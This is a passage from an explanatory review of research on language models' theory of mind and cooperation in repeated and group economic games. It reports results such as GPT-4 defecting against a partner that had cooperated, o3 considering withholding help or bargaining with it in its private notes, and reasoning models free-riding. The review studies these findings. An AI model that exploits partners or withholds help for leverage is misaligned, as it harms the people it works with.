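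De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories require the reader to picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) supports that explanation, reporting that models make far fewer errors on Ullman's stories when the text states what the scene implies. If so, the models have difficulty working out what Adu can see, but may still understand that seeing the flower would change Adu's belief.

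The stories themselves may also have caused the failures. Ullman's version with the cat on top of the containers included the sentence "John looks around the room". The new version leaves that sentence out but still says that Adu doesn't know what happened in the room, so a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment before Adu notices the flower. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so nobody knows how many would say "on the chest". The newest model they tested was GPT-5, and there is no comparable evidence on whether its successors still fail.

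A set of ordinary false-belief and true-belief questions gives better evidence of a bias. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these results for o3-mini, an older reasoning model:

| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini got nearly every false-belief question right, but apparently because it treated almost everyone as mistaken. Its average score across all stories did not improve, although a test with only false-belief stories would have shown a huge improvement.

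### What a pass shows

Kosinski presented the early results as a dilemma in which psychologists must either accept the tests as valid and conclude that models that pass them have theory of mind, or reconsider the tests. Ullman rejected the dilemma because people also judge behaviour by what produces it. For example, a friendly "have a nice day" is meaningful when a person says it, but not when a sensor sets off a recording. Children learn from far less text than models do, so a test that gives good evidence of theory of mind in a child can give poor evidence of it in a model.

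Another objection is that models can predict what others will do but may not use those predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Riemer and others' distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting another's behaviour when asked, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, a person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will say so and start playing paper, whereas a model might predict rock and still play scissors.

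The best evidence for such a gap comes from interactive tests. In Decrypto, a word game in which players give a teammate clues that an eavesdropper should not understand, models did worse than people and even worse than simple programs that compare word meanings. Reasoning models did worse than older models. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini was bad at choosing suitable actions in a simulated scenario, but a model that small is a weak guide to larger ones. A model can also do poorly in a game for other reasons, such as giving bad clues.

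The best evidence on the other side is GPT-5's play in rock-paper-scissors, where it had to predict its opponent's moves without being prompted to and use those predictions to choose its own. At least one model can therefore do both in a simple game. Decrypto may be harder because its clues are open-ended.

Even literal success may not depend on anything specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave two models three tasks with the same structure:

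- **Belief:** a character misses a change and still has the old belief.
- **Photograph:** a photo still shows an object where it used to be.
- **Code:** a program copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value.

Each task requires the model to detect that a record is out of date, but the record is a person's belief only in the first task. The researchers tested all 1,920 attention heads, which are small components of the model, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They recorded each head's output while the model processed one version of a task, inserted that output while the model processed another version, and measured how far the answer shifted.

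Mostly the same heads mattered in every task. Their effects had a correlation of 0.87 between the belief and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs at least as much as one taken from the belief stories. Transfer to code was weaker, with less than 40 per cent of the effect of a signal taken from the code task itself.

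In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The model's method therefore seems more general than the human one, although Sahin and colleagues do not rule out some additional processing specific to beliefs. Their result also counts against the idea that the model only memorised false-belief stories, since memorisation would not explain why the same attention heads handle lists in Python. A general ability to notice outdated records could help a partner know what a colleague has missed, but it would help less in working out what the colleague wants.

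Both models in that experiment were answering questions. Van Duijn and colleagues propose changing a model's internal record of a partner's belief during a cooperative game, such as the card game Hanabi, to see whether the model's next move changes. They know of no one who has tried this.

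## Cooperation between two players in repeated games

An agent that can predict its partner's behaviour may use the prediction to help or exploit that partner. Behavioural economists test whether people help or exploit each other by having them play simple games repeatedly with the same partner. Researchers now give the same games to language models.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes

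Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, concentrated on two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the points, with yours first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| You defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns you more whatever your partner does. You get 10 points instead of 8 if your partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. But both players would earn more if both cooperated, 8 points each instead of 5. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum, an outcome that cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The game is the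 standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

The Battle of the Sexes is about a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers football and the other ballet:

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| You choose football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
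| You choose ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In this game, neither player gains by betraying the other. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the difficulty is agreeing on one. People who play repeatedly often alternate between the two, which gives each player 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points over ten rounds.

### Repetition and the price of a grudge

Repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player can reward or punish the partner in later rounds. A known last round undermines this. In a ten-round game, players who care only about points defect in round ten because they cannot be punished later. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

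The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, so games last ten rounds on average. Your partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until you defect and then defecting for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect 80 points. If you always defect, you can expect 10 points from the first round and 5 from each of nine more, or 55 in total. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns you at least as many points as always defecting if the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent.

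Tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of computer strategies in 1980, is more forgiving than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose your partner defects in round one of ten. The table compares your total with your partner's, depending on how each of you plays from then on:

| Your strategy | Partner then always cooperates | Partner then plays tit-for-tat |
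|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 90, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 74, 74 | 50, 50 |
| Ignore a single defection | 72, 82 | 72, 82 |

In the first column, tit-for-tat loses round one 0 to 10, wins round two 10 to 0 and then earns 8 points in each of the other eight rounds. Grim trigger earns 10 points in every round after the first, which is better for you but lowers the joint total from 148 to 100. In the second column, your partner can retaliate. Grim trigger leads to mutual defection from round three, while two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other. Ignoring the first defection earns 22 points more than either strategy. Whether forgiveness earns you more therefore depends on whether your partner retaliates.

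### GPT-4's refusal to forgive

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all of which are long out of date. The models played each other in 1,224 ten-round games from six families of two-player, two-option games. In each round, a model received the rules, the history so far and a request to choose between two options neutrally labelled F and J.

The researchers scored each model by its share of the points it would have won if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 did best, with 85 per cent overall, 87 per cent on games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type and 80 per cent on the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. This measure favours exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who defects against a constant cooperator scores 100 per cent, while two players who always cooperate score 80 per cent each.

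The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma against three simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 cooperated with the third program in the first round, but after the program's one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving, but their experiment can't distinguish a grudge from exploitation, because GPT-4's partner was a program that defected once and then kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When they told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would do this, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the highest possible score against that partner. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again. A partner that played tit-for-tat after its first defection would make a better test. Cooperating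 would then earn more points, so an exploiter that understood the game would return to it, while a grudge-holder would not.

### Knowing the pattern and not taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, one scripted partner alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 85, so selfishness can't explain GPT-4's failure to alternate.

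When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it correctly predicted the alternation from round five. As an observer of someone else's game, it did so from round three. But it did not act on these predictions when choosing its own moves, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind described earlier.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began taking turns in round five. The new prompt also gave GPT-4 room to reason, whereas the usual one allowed only a one-token answer. To show that thinking about the partner made the difference, an experimenter would need to compare this prompt with one that asked for another kind of reasoning.

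The improvement carried over to games with people. In the final experiment, 195 participants played both games for ten rounds each. They thought their partner could be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, with either the ordinary prompt or the one that asked for a prediction first. When GPT-4 had the second prompt, people scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes and matched their partner more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common, but people's scores did not clearly change. People were also more likely to think this version of GPT-4 was human.

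### Differences between companies and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 later models on 38 games. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition but very differently in ten games about cooperation, which included four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sixteen mostly small models played each other as well as scripted strategies, while nine larger models played only the scripted strategies. The table keeps the two groups apart:

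| Opponents | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scripts | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| Models and scripts | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Models and scripts | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| Models and scripts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Models and scripts | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Models and scripts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39–40% |
| Scripts only | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Scripts only | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% |
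| Scripts only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in models' cooperation than size or generation did. Cooperation fell sharply from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next and rose sharply in Google's, so a result for one version does not reliably predict the result for the next.

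Affonso suggests that the 30-point gap between Claude Haiku and the larger Claude models could mean that cooperation increases with capability. But the two groups faced different opponents, and a model that returns cooperation will cooperate more with cooperative partners. The larger models also played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual figures are less precise.

Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. The figures were 77.5 and 2.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.1 and 1.0 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso calls Opus a reciprocator and Gemini a grudge-holder, partly because Gemini cooperated less often after a defection. However, GPT-4.1 is also classed as a reciprocator, although it cooperated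 only 1.5 per cent of the time after a defection, less often than Gemini.

The move straight after a defection is the wrong place to look for a grudge. Suppose that a scripted partner defects only in round two:

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |

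If a partner defects only in round two, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in round three. They differ in round four, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) therefore uses a better measure of forgiveness than a player's first response to a defection. It counts how often a player keeps defecting after a partner who defected has gone back to cooperating.

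Messages can make forgiveness more likely. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an agent with no assigned personality cooperated again after 9 per cent of mutual defections without communication, and after 22 per cent when the players could exchange messages. One explanation is that messages help an agent tell a mistake from an attempt to exploit it.

### Longer memory

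A program can keep an exact record of every past move, which may make forgiveness harder. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven freely downloadable models on four games and report that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

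The Prisoner's Dilemma was mostly an exception. With one past round visible, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Five of them still cooperated in every round with 80 visible. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97 per cent with two visible rounds to 85 per cent with 80, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 92 to 21 per cent. The 21 per cent figure is rough because it varied widely between the three runs.

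If a model is given only the last two rounds, a defection drops out of its record after two more rounds, so the model returns to cooperation whether or not it has any tendency to forgive. If it is given 80 rounds, the defection stays in the record much longer, along with every act of retaliation that followed. To test whether the content of the record mattered, and not just its length, Liu and colleagues used a trust game, in which a player takes a risk in the hope that the partner will reciprocate. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

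Liu and colleagues also argue that reasoning before each move makes the problem worse. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 7 per cent of rounds with it, but the effect on that model was smaller in the other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B did badly either way, averaging 117 points a round without reasoning and 114 with it. Constant cooperation earns 200 points a round and constant defection about 100.

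In another experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from a different game. The model then cooperated in almost every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with 80 rounds in view. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate and partly to think ahead.

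### Recognising a textbook game

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model may be recalling its choice from training. The simplest check is to rename the options. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even with different payoffs. When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested played a noisy mixture of the two, so the near-perfect cooperation had depended on the labels.

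Akata and colleagues used neutral letters from the start, and also changed the order of the options, switched between points, dollars and coins, and added cover stories such as a cooking competition. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two of the versions that varied the order, letters and units, and both exceptions used coins. When the payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes were changed, GPT-4 switched to its new preferred option but still did not take turns. Affonso also randomised the letters and their order, but did not run the planned cover stories at scale, so the differences between companies' models may be partly specific to one style of prompt.

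A model may recognise a game even when its labels are neutral. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often identified a disguised game of noughts and crosses from its rules alone, though much less often when the disguise was heavier. The Prisoner's Dilemma has fewer rules than noughts and crosses, so it may be harder to disguise.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) proposes a stronger check, which changes the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator earns 6 points instead of 10, and cooperating with a defector earns 6 instead of 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the partner does (8 against 6, or 6 against 5). A model that still defects is repeating the textbook answer without taking the new payoffs into account.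 If the model cooperates, it may have worked out the payoffs or may be cooperating out of habit, so it has to play the original version as well.

Researchers who think models reason about these games cite their success in tournaments. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models did at least as well as tit-for-tat against 240 classic strategies. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models could not have memorised games against new opponents, that each model had its own style, and that their explanations changed as they worked out what an opponent was doing. These are good arguments that the models did not rely on memorised sequences of moves, but weaker arguments that they did not rely on a memorised strategy, because a strategy such as tit-for-tat, once learned, can be applied to new opponents.

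A recalled strategy can still be a disposition if the model uses it consistently. A person who learned tit-for-tat from a book and always plays it is a reliable partner. But a model may use the strategy only in situations that resemble the textbook examples.

A model that misunderstands the prompt can also seem to have a disposition it lacks. Fontana and colleagues therefore asked their models about the rules and the history of the game, such as what a player had done in round five. They also ran each 100-round game 100 times, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a disposition.

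### Reasoning to a fixed depth

Another way to test for recall is to check whether a model adjusts to its place in the game. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models reason to a fixed depth that they associate with a type of game, and do not revise it as they play. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family, under 360 combinations of settings.

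The measure of depth comes from a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to the Nash equilibrium of 0. People's guesses average about 37. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 almost every time. That number is two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50, so measuring a player's depth from a guess requires knowing the starting point.

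In the second game, four players contributed to a shared pot over ten rounds. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more of its 20 tokens when the game had no fixed end, which fits the logic of repeated games. But it generally kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt announced the last round. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not reasoning backward from the last round. This is reasonable evidence about Qwen 2.5 but not about newer models. GPT-5, for instance, adapted to its opponents in the rock-paper-scissors experiment described earlier.

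### Cooperation as an outcome and as a motive

An agent may cooperate because it values the partner's gain, because it expects the partner to cooperate in return, or because it copies whatever the partner does. All three can produce the same outcome. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the prompt told the models to aim for long-term reward, and another round was almost certain. Cooperating was therefore a good strategy, so the models' cooperation is not evidence that they valued the partner's gain.

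When players know which round is last, they cannot expect cooperation in that round to be repaid. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round one and more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. Its earlier cooperation therefore depended on having more rounds to play. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100 per cent and still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

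Affonso interprets Opus's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, noting that Opus still mentioned fairness in its written reasoning at the end. But Affonso concedes that the model may not have applied backward induction. Opus copying its opponent's previous move would also explain the result. If 60 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, Opus's usual responses to cooperation and defection would by themselves produce about 57 per cent cooperation in round ten.

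A more demanding test would pair the model with a partner that had cooperated throughout, and would first check that the model knew no rounds remained. The experimenter could then raise the reward for defecting from 10 points to 20 or 100 to see how many points the model would give up to keep cooperating. Even if its motive were still uncertain, a model that kept cooperating would be a safer partner in a final or one-off deal, where Gemini 3 Pro's kind of cooperation fails.

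## Cooperation in groups that share a resource

A player with one partner can answer a defection by defecting too. This works badly in a larger group, because a player who stops cooperating also hurts the members who cooperated. Behavioural economists study this problem with games in which people pay into a common pot, take from a common stock, or pay together to prevent a disaster.

### The public goods game

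In the public goods game, each player privately decides how much of an endowment to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each of them gave:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) ÷ number of players

Suppose ten players have 10 tokens each, and the experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes one token gets back 0.3 and so loses 0.7, while the other nine players gain 2.7 between them.

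| | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 10 | 30 | – |
| Nine give 10 and one gives nothing | 27 | 37 |
| Nobody gives | – | 10 |

A player always ends up with 7 more tokens by giving nothing than by giving 10, but if everyone gives nothing, each ends up with 10 tokens instead of the 30 they would have if everyone gave 10.

People usually contribute some of their endowment but not all of it. Affonso cites an analysis of many such experiments in which people gave 37.7 per cent on average. They tend to start at about half and then give less each round. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, out of a possible 20. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token that the others give on average. A few free-riders can therefore gradually lower the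 whole group's contributions.

Punishment can stop the decline. After seeing what everyone gave, a player may pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In the example above, three players who each spend 1 token on punishing the free-rider remove 9 tokens, more than the 7 gained by free-riding. Because punishing costs tokens, each player would prefer that someone else did it, but people punish anyway, and contributions rise. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in 2006, participants chose every round between a group with sanctions and one without, and by the final rounds about 93 per cent chose the group with sanctions.

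### Models that reward instead of punishing

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of Gürerk's game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a member could pay 1 token to give another member 1 or take away 3. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model exceeded 0.88.

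Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. The low rate of punishment is weak evidence that they didn't, because some groups had almost nobody to punish. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone, for instance, but none of them ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. Planting a free-rider in each group would be a better test.

Other results on punishment are mixed. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have, and in 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They did propose penalties that the simulation or an overseer would apply, which would cost members nothing to enforce. In Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5, the option to punish made no difference to contributions, and the agents sometimes punished contributors. By contrast, *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a model that developers trained with rewards for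 collective results. Its contributions stayed near the maximum throughout training with punishment, but without it they peaked, collapsed and only partly recovered.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main finding was that reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 5.4, and 69 per cent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

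Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four models with reasoning counterparts in a one-round game. Each of four players had 100 points and gave all or nothing, and the experimenters doubled the pot. The table shows how often each model gave in 100 trials:

| Without reasoning | | With reasoning | |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
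| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, because the developers trained the two models differently. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning better, since the researchers switched it on and off in a single model, and the effect was small. When they had GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, its rate of giving fell from 96 to 33 per cent. However, the steps may have pushed the model towards keeping the points, since GPT-4o wrote them itself and, in the example Li and Shirado give, the last step includes making sure of one's own interest.

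In a single round, a player earns the most by keeping the points, and the prompt did not specify whose payoff the models should prioritise. Keeping the points may therefore reflect a better understanding of the game rather than more selfishness. The ten-round version is more worrying because the reasoning models also earned less themselves. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept giving, while groups of four o1 agents gave about 20 per cent of the time and earned much less. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o gave less and less, and the overall rate of giving fell below half.

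*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites both studies as a sign that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. Later evidence does not support this as a general rule. Affonso found that cooperation varied more with the company that made the model than with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within half a percentage point of each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lose nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 considered withholding help or bargaining with it in 39.3 per cent of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, did so in none.

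The same model can give more when it reasons more. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. Removing reasoning also does not guarantee cooperation. In the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma with or without reasoning.

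Newer reasoning models also adapt to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. As a control, the models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for both the player and the partner. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the non-reasoning models did not always do so, so some of their choices in other games may reflect confusion about the rules.

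When longer reasoning goes with less cooperation, the cause may be something other than greed. *Avalon-M1* describes a stag hunt, in which players earn most if they all hunt a stag together, but each can take a smaller guaranteed payoff alone. Late in training, the model reasoned for longer and chose the stag less often. It mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but not its own interest. Reasoning clearly lowered giving in some models from 2024 and early 2025, but what a model was trained to value and whom it is playing with seem to matter more than reasoning does.

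### Taking from a common stock

In a common-pool game, players take from a stock that grows back. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a version in which a greedy player takes an equal share of the whole stock and a restrained player takes half of that. The remainder then grows by 2 × remainder × (1 − remainder ÷ capacity), but never beyond capacity. Suppose that four players fish in a lake that holds 16 tons:

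- If all four are restrained, they take 2 tons each. The 8 tons left grow by 8, and the lake is full again.
- If one is greedy, that player takes 4 tons and the others take 2 each. The 6 tons left grow by 7.5, so the next round starts with 13.5.
- If all four are greedy, they take 4 tons each and there are no fish left to breed.

Over 20 rounds, restraint earns each player 40 tons and greed earns each player 4.

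*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the first well-known shared-resource simulation for language models, with scenarios about a fishery, a pasture and pollution. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five copies of a model privately choose how much to take each month and talk between harvests. A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the stock collapses. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reuses GovSim with newer models, lists its measures: how long the stock survives, how often it survives to the end, the total harvest, inequality and overuse.

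In the original study, smaller models regularly exhausted the stock. They may have been selfish, but even a selfish player should leave enough fish for next month, so they may simply have failed to work out how much they could take. GovSim includes a control for this, in which the researchers tell each agent the largest harvest per person that would not reduce next month's stock. Groups that overfish only without this information have a problem with forecasting. The model in *Avalon-M1* played a fishing game in which the instructions stated the sustainable quota. It asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. This is good evidence that the model respects a stated limit, but it doesn't show whether the model could have calculated that limit itself.

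### Paying to prevent a disaster

In a collective-risk game, a group has to reach a target or its members risk losing whatever they have left. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, there was a chance, announced in advance, that a disaster would wipe out everyone's remaining units.

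An equal share of the target is 20 units. At a risk of 90 per cent, players who all pay their share keep 20 units each, while players who all pay nothing keep 4 on average. At a risk of 10 per cent, players who all pay nothing keep 36 on average. The group therefore does best to pay nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent. In an earlier experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

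Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. With the original instructions, four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk. The zero-risk condition is the key control because paying there benefits nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain those payments.

The original instructions told players that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference. The researchers then added that the only thing that mattered was the player's own final payoff. The table gives the average amount paid per player:

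| | No risk, original instructions | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once they had a stated goal, Claude and Gemini stopped paying when there was no risk, so their earlier payments were partly a response to unclear instructions. They still paid a full share when the risk was small. A very cautious player might do the same, but both models mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which strategy earned more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small payment at low risk to a full share at high risk.

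A group's success rate may not show how close it came to failing. Under the original instructions, Qwen usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups fell short of the target by the amount of that last payment. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced one Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

### Groups of hundreds

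Asking a model for every move is too expensive in very large groups, so Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They told the models to be either collective or selfish, and collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The programs played all three kinds of game in groups of up to 256.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who were earning more. The table shows the groups' total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0 per cent is the worst possible result and 100 per cent the best:

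| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish programs. Small groups did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperators, and those groups earned enough for others to copy them.

The larger groups also had a lower return on contributions. The public goods multiplier was always 2, so a contributor got back half of each token in a group of 4 but only 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at one half and isolate the effect of size. The result also depends on the assumption that users copy high earners. It shows which programs would spread if users did this, but doesn't measure how selfish the models are without instructions.

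### The same average from different individuals

Researchers sometimes use groups of language models as stand-ins for people. The usual check is whether the groups cooperate about as much as human groups do, but very different individuals can produce the same average. Here are two invented groups, with the share of rounds in which each player cooperates:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Average |
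|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Group B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A rule that expels anyone who never cooperates would remove half of group A and nobody from group B. Someone who knew only the averages would expect the rule to affect both groups equally.

Two players with the same cooperation rate can also follow opposite rules. Suppose each player's neighbours cooperate in half of the rounds. The first player cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its neighbours cooperate and 20 per cent of the time after they defect, while the second does the reverse. Both average 40 per cent. If the neighbours start cooperating in every round, the first player's rate rises to 60 per cent and the second's falls to 20 per cent.

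Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found both kinds of mismatch. They used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each participant played the Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours at once. The agents played with the same payoffs on the same two networks, a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours. The options were called green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

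The researchers tried nine freely downloadable models on the grid and chose Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human one. Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the shape of the network made little difference in either case. The match in level was only approximate, and choosing the best of nine models made some resemblance likely. These are the average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals:

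| | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |

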